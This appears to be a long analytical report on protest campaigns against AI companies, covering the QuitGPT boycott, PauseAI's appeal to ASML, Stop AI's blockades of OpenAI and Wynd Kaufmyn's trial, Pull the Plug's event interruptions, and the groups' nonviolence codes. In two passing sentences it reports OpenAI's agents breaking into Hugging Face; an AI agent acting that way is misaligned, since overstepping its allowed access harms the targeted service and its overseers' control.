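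Most of ChatGPT's decline had causes other than the QuitGPT boycott. Its share of the American market for chatbot apps fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, before the boycott had properly begun, while Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok gained. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses. OpenAI had also missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, too early for QuitGPT to have been the cause.

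The revenue at stake was also small. Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, imagines 10 million people leaving ChatGPT, far more than he thought had left. If 5% of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month, or $120 million a year. That is 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion in revenue the company was aiming for in 2026. Studies of boycotts often look for an effect on share prices, but OpenAI had no listed shares.

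OpenAI did not comment on the campaign at first. It later said that its employees' political donations were personal and that the company had given nothing to such funds. It had published no cancellation figures by mid-November, according to Everything PR News' *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026). Sam Altman wrote of the Pentagon deal, "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday," and said he would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, as eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports. That is the clearest concession in this case, though the boycott was only one of several pressures on him that week, and the contract remained in place.

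Anthropic gained most from the anger. Claude reached first place in Apple's American App Store, and its daily sign-ups had quadrupled since the start of the year, according to Fortune (2026). That is a good result for people who object to Brockman's donations, but not for people who want frontier development to stop, because customers who move from OpenAI to Anthropic are still paying a company to continue it.

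### The appeal to ASML and the Dutch government

PauseAI appealed to a supplier, the Dutch company ASML. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. AI developers need those chips to train frontier models, and the Dutch government decides whether ASML may export the machines. PauseAI thinks a pause is enforceable partly because so few companies control this supply chain. A restriction on ASML would affect every AI developer, including those that refuse to make any promises.

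This case fits the definition of a campaign least well. ASML's lack of competitors for these machines is easy to check, but the company has broken no promise and does not build frontier models. Its ordinary business is a grievance only to people who already accept PauseAI's view of where AI is heading.

Ending ASML's sales would also work slowly, because the machines it has already delivered would keep running. It would limit how many chips the world could make in future years, but it wouldn't stop a training run this month. Ending maintenance and spare parts would work sooner, but the same machines make chips for phones and laptops. The government has used its power over sales before, and has never let ASML sell these machines to China. But it did that for security reasons and under American pressure, and restricting one country is much easier to defend to voters than restricting everyone.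 ASML still sells the machines to its other customers, and neither the company nor the government has publicly adopted PauseAI's aim.

### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Could outsiders check the claim? | Could one company grant the demand alone? | Who bore the cost? | Did anything change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety report | Mostly, though only Google knew who had tested the model | Yes | Google, in bad publicity | Google named some testers and gave earlier access to its next model, perhaps for other reasons |
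| OpenAI's military rule | Yes, by comparing two versions of the policy | Yes, by giving up military clients | OpenAI, but very little | No; its military work grew |
| QuitGPT | Yes for the donations and the Pentagon deal | Partly; the donations were the Brockmans' own | OpenAI, in lost users | Altman said he would amend the Pentagon contract |
| ASML | Its monopoly, yes; the harm it does, no | ASML could stop selling, at great expense | Nobody yet; a halt would hurt ASML and every buyer of advanced chips | No |

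The 2024 protesters had the grievance that was easiest to check, and OpenAI could have met their demand on its own, but they got nothing. Agreeing would have meant turning away a rich client, and a single afternoon's protest did the company almost no harm. Google, by contrast, could name its testers at no expense, and its silence was becoming embarrassing in front of politicians and journalists. QuitGPT made refusal more damaging than either of those campaigns did, but Altman still conceded only terms that let him keep the contract. These four cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that a campaign has its best chance when the company would lose little by granting the demand.

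### Whether campaigns punish the companies that make promises

Some people worried about AI also objected that the DeepMind campaign singled out a company that was behaving better than some of its rivals. xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released that July. Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was also concerned about other apparent violations and had chosen Google because DeepMind is based in London. That is a sensible reason for a British group with few volunteers, but it means protesters can choose a company more for its location than for its conduct.

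Other executives might conclude that it is safer to promise nothing. Suppose a promise earns a company goodwill worth 3, and keeping it costs 2. If nobody checks, the company gains 3 by breaking the promise and only 1 by keeping it, so it will make the promise and break it. If a campaign creates bad publicity that does 4 in damage when the promise is broken, breaking it leaves the company at −1, and keeping it becomes the better choice. But if keeping the promise costs 5, the company ends up at −2 by keeping it and −1 by breaking it, so its best option is to promise nothing and get 0. The objection is therefore stronger for promises that are expensive to keep, such as a pause, than for those that cost little to keep, such as naming testers.

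The campaigners reply that a promise protects no one if nobody enforces it, and that Google had already received credit for making this one. The letter to Hassabis warned that other companies would not take safety commitments seriously if an industry leader dropped them when convenient. PauseAI's defenders added that exposing Google's lapse told the public more than targeting Meta or xAI would have, because few people knew about the lapse, while those two companies already had poor reputations on safety. Customers can also reward a company for keeping to its limits, as they did when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

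Some critics accepted that Google had fallen short but doubted that it mattered much. They thought the greatest danger would come from models that companies use internally before any release, and that a strict release-day deadline might lead to rushed tests. Defenders of the campaign replied that Google's promise was about public releases, so campaigners had leverage there.

None of these replies addresses a company that never makes a promise. Miller argued that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that Britain needed real regulation, which would also bind companies that had promised nothing. Peter Kyle, who became the minister responsible for technology after the 2024 election, had said during the campaign that he would require leading AI companies to share their safety tests. But by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI, partly to stay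 closer to the Trump administration, so the campaigners could hold Google only to its voluntary promise.

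## Blocking doors, interrupting events, and the trial that followed

A company can ignore a hunger strike or a march more easily than a chained front door. It must either stop using the door or call the police, and if the police make arrests, a court may have to hear why the protesters did it. Stop AI built its early campaign against OpenAI on this sequence of blockade, arrest and trial.

### What a blockade is meant to do

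A blockade's most direct purpose is to waste the company's time, since employees who cannot get in do less work. The protesters also expect the police to arrest them. An arrest is evidence that they are serious and makes a better news story than a placard. A trial may let them question witnesses under oath and put their argument to a jury. Techdirt traces Stop AI's approach to the climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, which had used similar tactics in Britain.

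In October 2024 Stop AI claimed that a small group could easily stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading the entrances of AI companies' offices and data centres. One of its organisers thought a few people could only be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw public attention, and that many other communities would then have to act together to restrict the data, labour and hardware that AI companies need.

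Rough arithmetic supports the organiser. Suppose a blockade keeps 1,000 employees out for two hours before the police clear it. The company loses 2,000 hours of work, about what one full-time employee does in a year. Shutting the office for an eight-hour day would take four such blockades, and shutting it for a working year would take about 1,000. At three arrests per blockade, that would mean 3,000 arrests a year, or 150 for each of the roughly 20 members who have attended Stop AI's press conferences. These figures overstate the effect of a blockade, because employees can use another entrance or work from home.

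Companies train their models in data centres, but blocking the gate does not stop the computers inside, which need few people on site. A company can also spread its work over several data centres, far apart.

Stop AI's plan was also weak because a small group following it would soon run out of people. The organisers meant to return to OpenAI's gate after every release until a judge held them in custody to await trial, and two of them had said they were ready for that. At trial they planned to plead the necessity defence, the legal claim that a defendant broke a law to prevent a greater and imminent harm. They hoped that winning would leave them free to keep blocking doors.

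### The October sit-in and the chained doors

Stop AI announced a sit-in for noon on 21 October 2024 at the gate of an office OpenAI used on Florida Street in San Francisco. It said publicly beforehand that its members would be peaceful and expected to go to jail. One organiser believed the gate opened onto the public pavement, which would have made trespassing harder to prove. At first the police released the people they arrested, and the group kept coming back over the winter.

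The protest that led to a conviction took place on 22 February 2025 at OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that Sam Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group would lock the doors. Guido Reichstadter then put a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it. Before doing so, he claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to people's lives, so he already had the legal defence in mind. Several protesters sat in front of the door, and the police detained some of them, including Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn.

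It was a Saturday, and the offices were closed. The blockade therefore cost OpenAI almost no working time, and as an attempt to delay AGI it achieved nothing. It makes more sense as a way to get publicity and a trial. The defendants later said as much. They admitted that they had obstructed OpenAI's business, and told KQED they were taking the misdemeanour charges to court to raise awareness of their cause. (In American law a misdemeanour is a less serious crime, usually punishable by no more than a year in jail.)

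A judge ordered Reichstadter to stay away from OpenAI's premises. On Wednesday 3 December 2025, about two months after his hunger strike, he announced on X that he would keep protesting there, and the next day police arrested him outside the headquarters. On Friday he was still in the county jail without bond. Such an order gave the court an easy way to interrupt repeated blockades, because a protester can go to jail for coming back, whether or not he blocks anything.

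Reichstadter was free again by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026, when he spoke to supporters outside City Hall. He had gone to jail before Kaufmyn, although reports call her the first person jailed for protesting against AI. He was held as a defendant awaiting trial, while she was serving a sentence.

### The subpoena served on Sam Altman

In November 2025, the blockades led to an attempt to serve OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena, a legal order to give evidence. Altman was on stage with the basketball coach Steve Kerr at the Sydney Goldstein Theater in San Francisco when a man climbed up and said he had a subpoena for him. The Express Tribune dates this to Monday 3 November, while Landymore, writing in Futurism, says it was a Tuesday. The audience booed, and the moderator, Manny Yekutiel, stepped in the man's way. A member of the security staff took the papers,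 and Altman never touched them. He may still have been legally served, because a person in California can refuse to take a subpoena and still have received it in law, according to The Daily Beast's *Billionaire AI Overlord Ambushed Onstage*.

The man was an investigator for the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, though the incident looked like a stunt by Stop AI. Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* reports that a spokesperson said Altman was a potential witness in a criminal case, and that investigators had already tried several times to serve him at OpenAI's headquarters and through its online portal. A defence team has good reason to look for a witness where it knows he will be. Serving Altman onstage also brought the case national attention, which Reichstadter credited to the blockades.

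The defence presumably wanted Altman to testify because of what he had said about AI. Kaufmyn often quoted his remark that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". If the head of OpenAI repeated that under oath, jurors would find it harder to dismiss her fear as eccentric. But she also had to show that the danger was imminent and that locking a door was necessary to prevent it, and Altman was very unlikely to agree with either claim.

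His lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) covers the same day in court, although the trial was still months away. The court quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Kaufmyn still hoped to have it reissued when her trial opened, but reports of the trial name Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as the expert.

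### Pull the Plug's interruptions in London

In London, Pull the Plug has interrupted industry events instead of blocking offices. An interruption lasts a minute or two, so the company loses hardly any working time. The protester reaches people who work in AI or invest in it, and gets a video to post afterwards.

In September 2026 a member of the group stood up during "Why London, Why Now?", a panel at a design software company's conference that included people from investment funds. According to the Turkish news report *Londra'da yapay zeka etkinliği, Pull the Plug eylemiyle kesintiye uğradı*, she told them people were frightened to hear of a 10% chance that AI would destroy everyone within ten years, and feared that 500 data centres would push two-thirds of the country into drought. She brought up the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that July and complained that the speakers were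 discussing AI's future but not people's fears. She wanted a temporary halt to some AI activity and a say for ordinary people. Staff removed her while she was still talking. The video of her speech received 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the Washington Post covered it.

A few weeks later four members met in a bar near Waterloo Bridge before going to a technology industry dinner at the Claremont hotel, where a senior executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. Two of them unrolled a banner and shouted "Pull the plug on Nvidia" and the same about Palantir, which sells surveillance and military software, until people at the dinner wrestled them out of the door. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before, filmed it. She said she wanted to show other people that they were not powerless, and that they could make executives uncomfortable "and get some answers".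 Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* credits the detailed account to the Guardian, and Formosa Deportiva carries the text of the Guardian report.

The activists got no answers at the dinner. Protesters who interrupted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in Berlin that October got a polite reply that committed him to nothing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Protest over Nvidia chips in Russian drones interrupts Huang*, reports that he told them, "All important issues, but let me get through my keynote." Greenpeace says its German activists projected "NVIDIA, clean up your dirty business" onto the stage during the same speech to protest AI's environmental and ethical harms. These protests can put a complaint in front of an executive, and a good speech can reach many people online, but the executive can avoid answering by waiting for staff to remove the protesters.

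They also carry some legal risk. In England, a person who trespasses on land and deliberately disrupts a lawful activity there commits the crime of aggravated trespass, which can apply inside a building. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, also sees a political risk. He called direct action "extremely counterproductive" and predicted that AI companies would use it to portray the whole movement as criminal. He was speaking of tactics such as climate protesters gluing themselves to roads, which inconvenience far more people than interrupting a dinner does.

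### The charges against Wynd Kaufmyn

Kaufmyn taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years and had spent short periods in jail for earlier protests, including some over nuclear weapons. She, Reichstadter and Kirchner were due to stand trial together on 5 December 2025, but the court moved the date to 29 January. Kirchner had disappeared, and the judge had issued a warrant for his arrest after he missed a hearing in November. When a trial began in 2026, Kaufmyn was the only defendant and the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco.

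The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026) gives the prosecution's account. The protesters chained OpenAI's front door with a large padlock and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called 911 and asked to have them removed. Police told the protesters that they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

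Kaufmyn faced four misdemeanour charges under California's Penal Code.

| Charge | Section | What the law forbids | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a business | 602.1(a) | Deliberately obstructing a business that is open to the public, then refusing to leave when asked | Guilty, but the judge then dismissed it, according to her lawyer |
| Trespassing with intent to interfere with a business | 602(k) | Entering land in order to obstruct a lawful business there | Guilty |
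| Unlawful assembly | 407 | Gathering with at least one other person to do something unlawful, or something lawful in a violent or disorderly way | Guilty |
| Refusing to disperse | 409 | Staying at a riot or unlawful assembly after a lawful warning to leave | Guilty |

The last offence, refusing to disperse, covers any unlawful assembly. News reports often add "at a riot", but nobody has described this assembly as violent.

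The police's offer to let Kaufmyn protest on the pavement was probably the most damaging evidence against her, because it meant they were not trying to silence the protest. She could have made the same speech a few feet away without the blockade. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said afterwards that the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". That is a strong description of putting a chain on an office that was closed. The prosecution had a better argument about the rule that an acquittal would imply. If a sincere fear entitled people to lock OpenAI's doors, it would also entitle people who were equally afraid of an abortion clinic, a vaccine factory or a newspaper to lock its doors.

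Kaufmyn pleaded not guilty but did not deny what she had done. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. The defence is appealing in simple cases, since nobody would want a court to punish someone for breaking a neighbour's window to rescue a child from a fire. Kaufmyn believed that OpenAI was putting every child in danger, and she had only helped keep a door shut for a short time.

### The necessity defence, step by step

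California's standard jury instruction on necessity, CALCRIM 3403, has six parts, and the defendant must prove all of them for the defence to succeed. The defendant only has to show that each part is more likely true than not, while prosecutors must prove the crime beyond a reasonable doubt.

First, the defendant must have acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else. Kaufmyn said in November 2025 that there was a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years". Extinction would be an extraordinary harm, but courts usually expect an emergency to be a matter of minutes or hours. Her side could reply that the time to act depends on when the danger becomes impossible to stop, which may be long before anyone dies. Reichstadter has often argued that nobody knows which day will be the last chance. But a person could have said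 this on any day since OpenAI began trying to build AGI, and an emergency that lasts for years starts to look like a political problem.

Stop AI had expected this problem in 2024, and an organiser said its members would also testify about harms already happening. Kaufmyn cited present harms too in *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, an interview she gave Democracy Now! from jail, where she blamed AI for mass surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and killings in Gaza. Present harms are easier to call an emergency, but it is harder to connect any of them to blocking a door in San Francisco on a Saturday.

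The necessity defence also requires that she had no adequate legal alternative. Kaufmyn could march, publish, sue or lobby, and the police had offered her somewhere to stand. Her best answer was that these methods had not worked and there was little time to try them again. Courts tend to treat a legal method as available even if it is slow and likely to fail. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court refused the defence to people who had disrupted an Arizona tax office to protest against US policy in El Salvador, partly because they could petition Congress. The ruling does not bind California's courts when they apply state law, but its reasoning fits this case fairly well. Kaufmyn herself said after her conviction that Stop AI was turning to City Hall because officials there were "the ones that need to stop those companies".

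The third requirement, that her act did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid, was the easiest for her to meet. Chaining a door could trap people in a fire, but this office was closed, and the police soon cut the chain. The inconvenience to OpenAI was trivial compared with human extinction, or even one death.

The fourth requirement was that she actually believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm. Few people could doubt that she feared AI, since she was in her late sixties, had nothing obvious to gain and was willing to go to jail. But a person can sincerely fear extinction without believing that a padlock will prevent it. The defendants had said they wanted to raise awareness, which suggests they hoped other people would prevent it. A prosecutor could use that statement to argue that the blockade was meant to send a message.

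A reasonable person must also have believed that the blockade was necessary to avert the danger. Russell's testimony mattered most on this point because a respected computer scientist who takes the risk seriously makes Kaufmyn's fear look reasonable. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* summarizes his position that companies should have to meet rigorous safety guarantees before they develop more capable AI. He thought it more unreasonable to let private companies create large risks for private gain than to protest as she did. That supports her view of the danger, but it does not establish that a reasonable person would have thought the blockade necessary.

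The defence could try to get around this by calculating the expected number of lives saved. About eight billion people are alive, so cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives on average, which far outweighs a padlock and an afternoon of police time. The argument has some ethical force, but as law it would excuse almost any minor crime, because anyone who fears a great enough disaster can claim to have reduced its chance by one in a billion. A man who thought that slowing American AI would hand the world to a dictatorship could use the same calculation to justify locking Stop AI's members in their house. The word "necessary" in the jury instruction is meant to require a closer connection between the act and preventing the disaster.

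The last requirement is that the defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency. Kaufmyn had not built any frontier models, so she easily met this requirement.

### The verdict and the sentence

The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts in June 2026. She told supporters that the verdict surprised her, given Russell's testimony, and made her "disappointed in humans", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026).

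Stop AI had said the trial would be the first time a jury of ordinary people considered the threat of extinction from AI. The group got a fuller hearing than Russell had in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where the judge limited what he could say about existential danger after OpenAI's lawyers objected, according to PoweredbyAI's *Elon Musk’s only AI expert witness at the OpenAI trial*. But the jurors in Kaufmyn's case did not have to decide whether AI might kill everyone. David Krueger of Evitable said in comments relayed by NDTV that they had rejected her necessity defence, but the verdict does not show which part of it failed. A juror could have believed all of Russell's testimony and still voted to convict because Kaufmyn had other ways to protest or because the chain had protected nobody.

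Mishaan said that the judge, Michael Begert, then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues". She did not give his reasoning in detail. One possible explanation is that the law on interfering with a business exempts people engaged in constitutionally protected activity on the premises. The trespassing charge could survive because the First Amendment's protection of speech does not normally include a right to occupy someone else's property. Several later reports still list the interference charge among her convictions, apparently following the district attorney's announcement, which came out before sentencing.

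Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail. Each day served counts as two, so she would spend seven days there. She also had to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order. Kaufmyn could have received up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get about 30 days.

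She surrendered on Friday 14 August. In *AI Safety Protester Jailed* (Khan, 2026), a human rights group condemned the sentence and urged the authorities not to punish peaceful protesters disproportionately. Seven days in jail is a hardship for a woman of 69 who hurt nobody. But the court punished her for blocking a door and refusing to move, and she could have avoided the charges without giving up her protest.

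Kaufmyn's jailing drew more publicity than the trial. When the trial opened, about 20 Stop AI members held a press conference at City Hall, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came in response to the group's press release. When Kaufmyn went to jail, newspapers and broadcasters in several countries covered the story. Krueger said Kaufmyn might be remembered as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". The comparison is flattering in one important way. Everyone could see why Parks broke a segregation law, because the law was itself the injustice, but Kaufmyn doesn't object to the law against trespassing, so her supporters have to explain how a locked door relates to superintelligence.

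### The Boston pipeline case and later defendants

Activists who hope to win with the necessity defence often cite a Boston case. In March 2018, Judge Mary Ann Driscoll found 13 people not responsible, by reason of necessity, for obstructing work on a gas pipeline in the city's West Roxbury neighbourhood. They had argued that the pipeline would worsen climate change and endanger people nearby. It was a rare success, and at first sight it resembles the outcome Stop AI wanted.

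The Boston defendants had an easier task than Kaufmyn. Shortly before their trial, prosecutors reduced the criminal charges to civil infractions, which are closer to parking tickets than to crimes. This meant there was no jury, and the defendants did not get the full trial with expert witnesses they had planned. Each of them explained to the judge why they had acted, and she accepted their explanations, while Kaufmyn had to persuade twelve jurors. The Boston defendants had also blocked the pipeline work they said was dangerous, at a site where people were digging, while Kaufmyn sat in front of an empty office. The pipeline protesters could also rely on a broad scientific consensus about climate change, but experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

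The law was not obviously more favorable to them. Massachusetts requires a clear and imminent danger and a reasonable expectation that breaking the law will be effective in directly reducing it. A stricter judge could easily have ruled the other way. The defendants received no penalty, but gas kept flowing through the pipeline, which the company had finished long before the ruling.

Their victory also did not free anyone else to block pipelines, because a trial court's decision generally binds only the people in that case. This undermines Stop AI's hope in 2024 that an acquittal might let its members barricade OpenAI as often as they liked. If they had blockaded it again after an acquittal, the police could have removed them, prosecutors could have brought new charges, and a new jury could have convicted them. A criminal acquittal also would not have prevented OpenAI from suing them for its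 losses.

Kaufmyn's conviction likewise does not establish that Reichstadter or Kirchner is guilty, or that necessity can never excuse a protest against AI. Another defendant might block a working laboratory just before a dangerous training run and have better evidence of what the run could do. By the time Kaufmyn went to jail, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and employees of AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. She said she was beginning to feel vindicated. Neither event could have helped her at trial, because the jury had to decide what a reasonable person would have believed in February 2025. But someone who blocks a door now could cite both.

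The case still showed prosecutors in San Francisco that a local jury can convict a protester after hearing a leading AI researcher testify for her. Defence lawyers can point out that Russell was able to testify and that a judge reportedly found a free speech problem with one of the charges, but another judge may refuse to follow these decisions.

Only a higher court could settle the wider legal questions. In California, an appeal against a misdemeanour conviction goes first to the appellate division of the county's superior court, and an unpublished decision there would have little effect on anyone else. Neither side can appeal against an acquittal, so a protester usually has to be convicted before her case can set a precedent.

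As of early December 2026, no news report had described Kaufmyn appealing her conviction, or Reichstadter or Kirchner standing trial over the blockades. The people police arrested at Anthropic's entrance on 19 November were at an earlier stage. If prosecutors charge them and they plead necessity, they will have to prove it to a separate jury.

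## The rules of nonviolence and how groups enforce them

Every group that protests at AI companies calls itself nonviolent or works alongside groups that do, but the groups disagree about whether nonviolence also rules out lawbreaking and insults. Wynd Kaufmyn broke California law when she sat in front of OpenAI's chained door, but Stop AI's rules allowed it. PauseAI's rules would have forbidden a volunteer from doing the same.

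### What each group forbids

PauseAI has the strictest rules. Under its code of conduct for protesters, everyone who joins one of its protests promises to avoid "any form of physical or verbal aggression", offensive language and derogatory remarks. They must obey every applicable law and follow police instructions unless these conflict with their own rights or safety. They also promise to report threatening behaviour to the organisers or the police. The last of the eight promises, headed "Action over doom", is to talk about solutions.

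Maxime Fournes of PauseAI Global has described the group's protests as people standing in one place and perhaps giving a speech, "not preventing people from going to work or blocking the streets". Its marches are a partial exception. Transformer reported that the London march in February 2026 briefly stopped traffic on a main road.

PauseAI US described its precautions in a November 2025 statement, reposted with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Organisers check placards and reject some, because a picture of blood, for example, could suggest violence even if the person carrying it didn't intend that. They don't allow figures of speech that someone could take as a threat. They consult the authorities and the building's security staff, and assign one volunteer to keep the pavement clear.

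Stop AI promises in its proposal that it "will never turn violent" and that it will condemn anyone who does. But it allows blockades and considers a criminal record unimportant compared with extinction. It also expects to help people in China and Russia peacefully resist their governments if necessary, and says its members should be prepared to die doing so. Its rule therefore protects other people without requiring members to keep themselves safe.

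The proposal has no rule about insults. In February 2025 a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a "fucking murderer", according to Transformer. Shah chairs the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors. By April 2026 Stop AI had new leaders, who said publicly that they were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements", Goldman reports. That may rule out such insults, though they did not say so.

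Stop the AI Race gives much less detail in its announcements. It wrote only that the march in March 2026 "will be nonviolent". In the invitation to its next march, it added the word "peaceful" and told people to bring their families and dogs. The group did not explain in either announcement what marchers could not do. Michaël Trazzi's chants with expletives that July would have broken PauseAI's code.

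Reports about Pull the Plug describe its tactics but not a code of conduct. Extinction Rebellion UK featured the group on a page encouraging readers to find people organising "nonviolent direct action". Pull the Plug's members evidently accept some disruption, since they have interrupted a panel and a dinner.

| Act | PauseAI | Stop AI | Stop the AI Race | Pull the Plug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | Bans them | No rule in its proposal | No stated rule | No known rule |
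| Trespass | Bans it as unlawful | Allows it | No stated rule | No known rule, but members disrupt private events |
| Blocking doors | Bans it | Allows and organises it | No stated rule | No known rule |
| Damage to property | Bans it as unlawful and violent | Bans it as violent, according to David Krueger | Unclear, since "nonviolent" may or may not cover property | No known rule |
| Protest at homes | No specific rule, but bans stalking and intimidation | No rule in its proposal | No stated rule | No known rule |
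| Threats | Bans them | Bans talk of violence on its forum | Implies a ban by promising nonviolence | No known rule |
| Injury | Bans it | Bans it | Implies a ban by promising nonviolence | No known rule |

The most serious gap in the rules concerns protests at people's homes. PauseAI's general code of conduct bans stalking, deliberate intimidation and threats, including those that involve sharing someone's private information. An organiser who published a chief executive's address to frighten him would break that code, but a few people quietly holding placards on the pavement outside his house might not. The groups could easily write a clearer rule, and the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 gave them a good reason to.

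### Why PauseAI and Stop AI's founders parted

Before he co-founded Stop AI, Sam Kirchner worked with PauseAI US on the February 2024 demonstration over OpenAI's military work. PauseAI US says it did most of the organising and that the protest followed its usual rules.

Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to do things that PauseAI did not allow, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. PauseAI US says its leaders' refusal led the two men to found Stop AI. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore told Goldman. PauseAI US's account sounds more like a departure than an expulsion, but both accounts attribute the split to lawbreaking. PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since.

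Stop AI's founders thought that standing outside with placards was too mild a response to an emergency. They consulted a 1973 book by the political scientist Gene Sharp, which lists sit-ins, obstruction and seeking imprisonment among its nonviolent methods. They could also cite Martin Luther King, whose movement held illegal sit-ins and marches and still counts as a model of nonviolence. Kirchner did not expect such tactics to frighten ordinary people away. In a 2024 press release, he said that PauseAI and stopping AGI altogether might look radical to "AI people and techies" but not to the general public.

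PauseAI's best argument for banning lawbreaking is that politicians take a smaller risk by supporting a group that obeys the law. PauseAI asks them to sign letters and meet its volunteers. Elmore was on her way to Washington to meet members of Congress when the attack on Altman's home took place, and she described her work there as "democratic change through democratic means". A ban on lawbreaking protects this access in a way that a ban on violence alone does not. The ban also leaves PauseAI dependent on each country's laws. If a government outlawed all demonstrations outside company offices, PauseAI's volunteers would have to stay away or change the rule.

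The separation let PauseAI truthfully say that it had nothing to do with the blockades, but also ended any influence PauseAI had over the people organising them. The groups' similar names still cause confusion, and both have had to issue statements about people who were not their members.

### Extinction Rebellion's code

Extinction Rebellion, the climate group that Pull the Plug's Frieda Lurken co-founded, shows that activists can be strict about speech and still break the law. Extinction Rebellion UK asks everyone at an action to follow six rules: respect everyone, including the police; use no violence, "physical or verbal"; carry no weapons; bring no alcohol or illegal drugs; answer for what they do; and take responsibility for themselves. A member could go to jail for sitting in a road without breaking any of these rules, but calling a speaker a murderer would break the rule against verbal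 violence.

At large actions, trained volunteers in white high-visibility vests try to calm arguments before they turn violent. According to Extinction Rebellion UK's *Rebel Code*, organisers may ask anyone who breaks the rules to leave. But Extinction Rebellion UK lets any person or group act in its name if the action fits its principles, so it can disown an action more easily than it can prevent one.

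Groups also disagree about the police. Stop the Money Pipeline, an American climate campaign aimed at the finance industry, tells protesters not to talk to the police, and warns that police and FBI infiltrators have often encouraged activists to use violence. PauseAI's protesters promise to cooperate with the police and may report threats to them. PauseAI's rule is better suited to stopping someone who is planning an attack alone, because the police, unlike a protest group, can search a house, though an activist who fears infiltrators might think the rule naive.

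The climate campaign also asks its members to stay nonviolent if police or passers-by attack them. The AI groups would benefit from adopting the same rule, since Pull the Plug's members faced something like an attack when people at the London dinner wrestled them out of the door.

### Nonviolence as a principle and as a strategy

An activist can reject violence because they think it is wrong or because they think it does not work. The two reasons usually lead to the same behaviour. But if the activist decides that a particular attack would work, only the moral reason against it remains.

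PauseAI has given both strategic and moral reasons for nonviolence. In its protest code, the group warns that violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message". After the attacks on Altman and his home, PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* called such acts "morally wrong". The group wrote that it avoids personal attacks because it believes they are unethical, not because they would fail to help its cause.

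Stop AI relies more on strategic arguments for nonviolence. It cites research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, which it takes to show that peaceful movements succeed about twice as often as violent ones. The proposal says violence will not work, then concedes that peaceful disobedience "may not work either". That passage would give a reader who had lost hope in both little reason to prefer peaceful disobedience. In a November 2025 statement, Stop AI also gave a moral reason, saying it wished no harm on anyone, including the people building superintelligence.

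Strategic nonviolence is fragile because an impatient activist can conclude that the strategy has failed, as Kirchner reportedly did that month. A moral commitment to nonviolence can also fail if someone decides that human extinction is the one case it doesn't cover. Extinction Rebellion tells its members that it chose nonviolence both on principle and because it works. This is sensible because a person who starts to doubt one reason still has the other.

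### David Krueger's case against violence

David Krueger, who runs Evitable, phoned AI companies in 2025 to warn their security teams about Kirchner. In an essay written just after the attack on Altman's home, he responded to a taunt that people worried about AI often hear, that they would be bombing the companies if they really thought AI could kill everyone. Krueger noted that the taunt usually comes from people who do not share the worry.

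Krueger first distinguished private violence from government force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had argued in TIME that states should be willing to use force to uphold limits on AI. Krueger defended this, saying it was hard to think of a more legitimate use of violence than a government preventing everyone's death. His argument is therefore about who may use force. He did not explain at length why governments may do what individuals may not. The usual answer is that governments act under public laws that courts can review and voters can change, and a bomber is under no such oversight.

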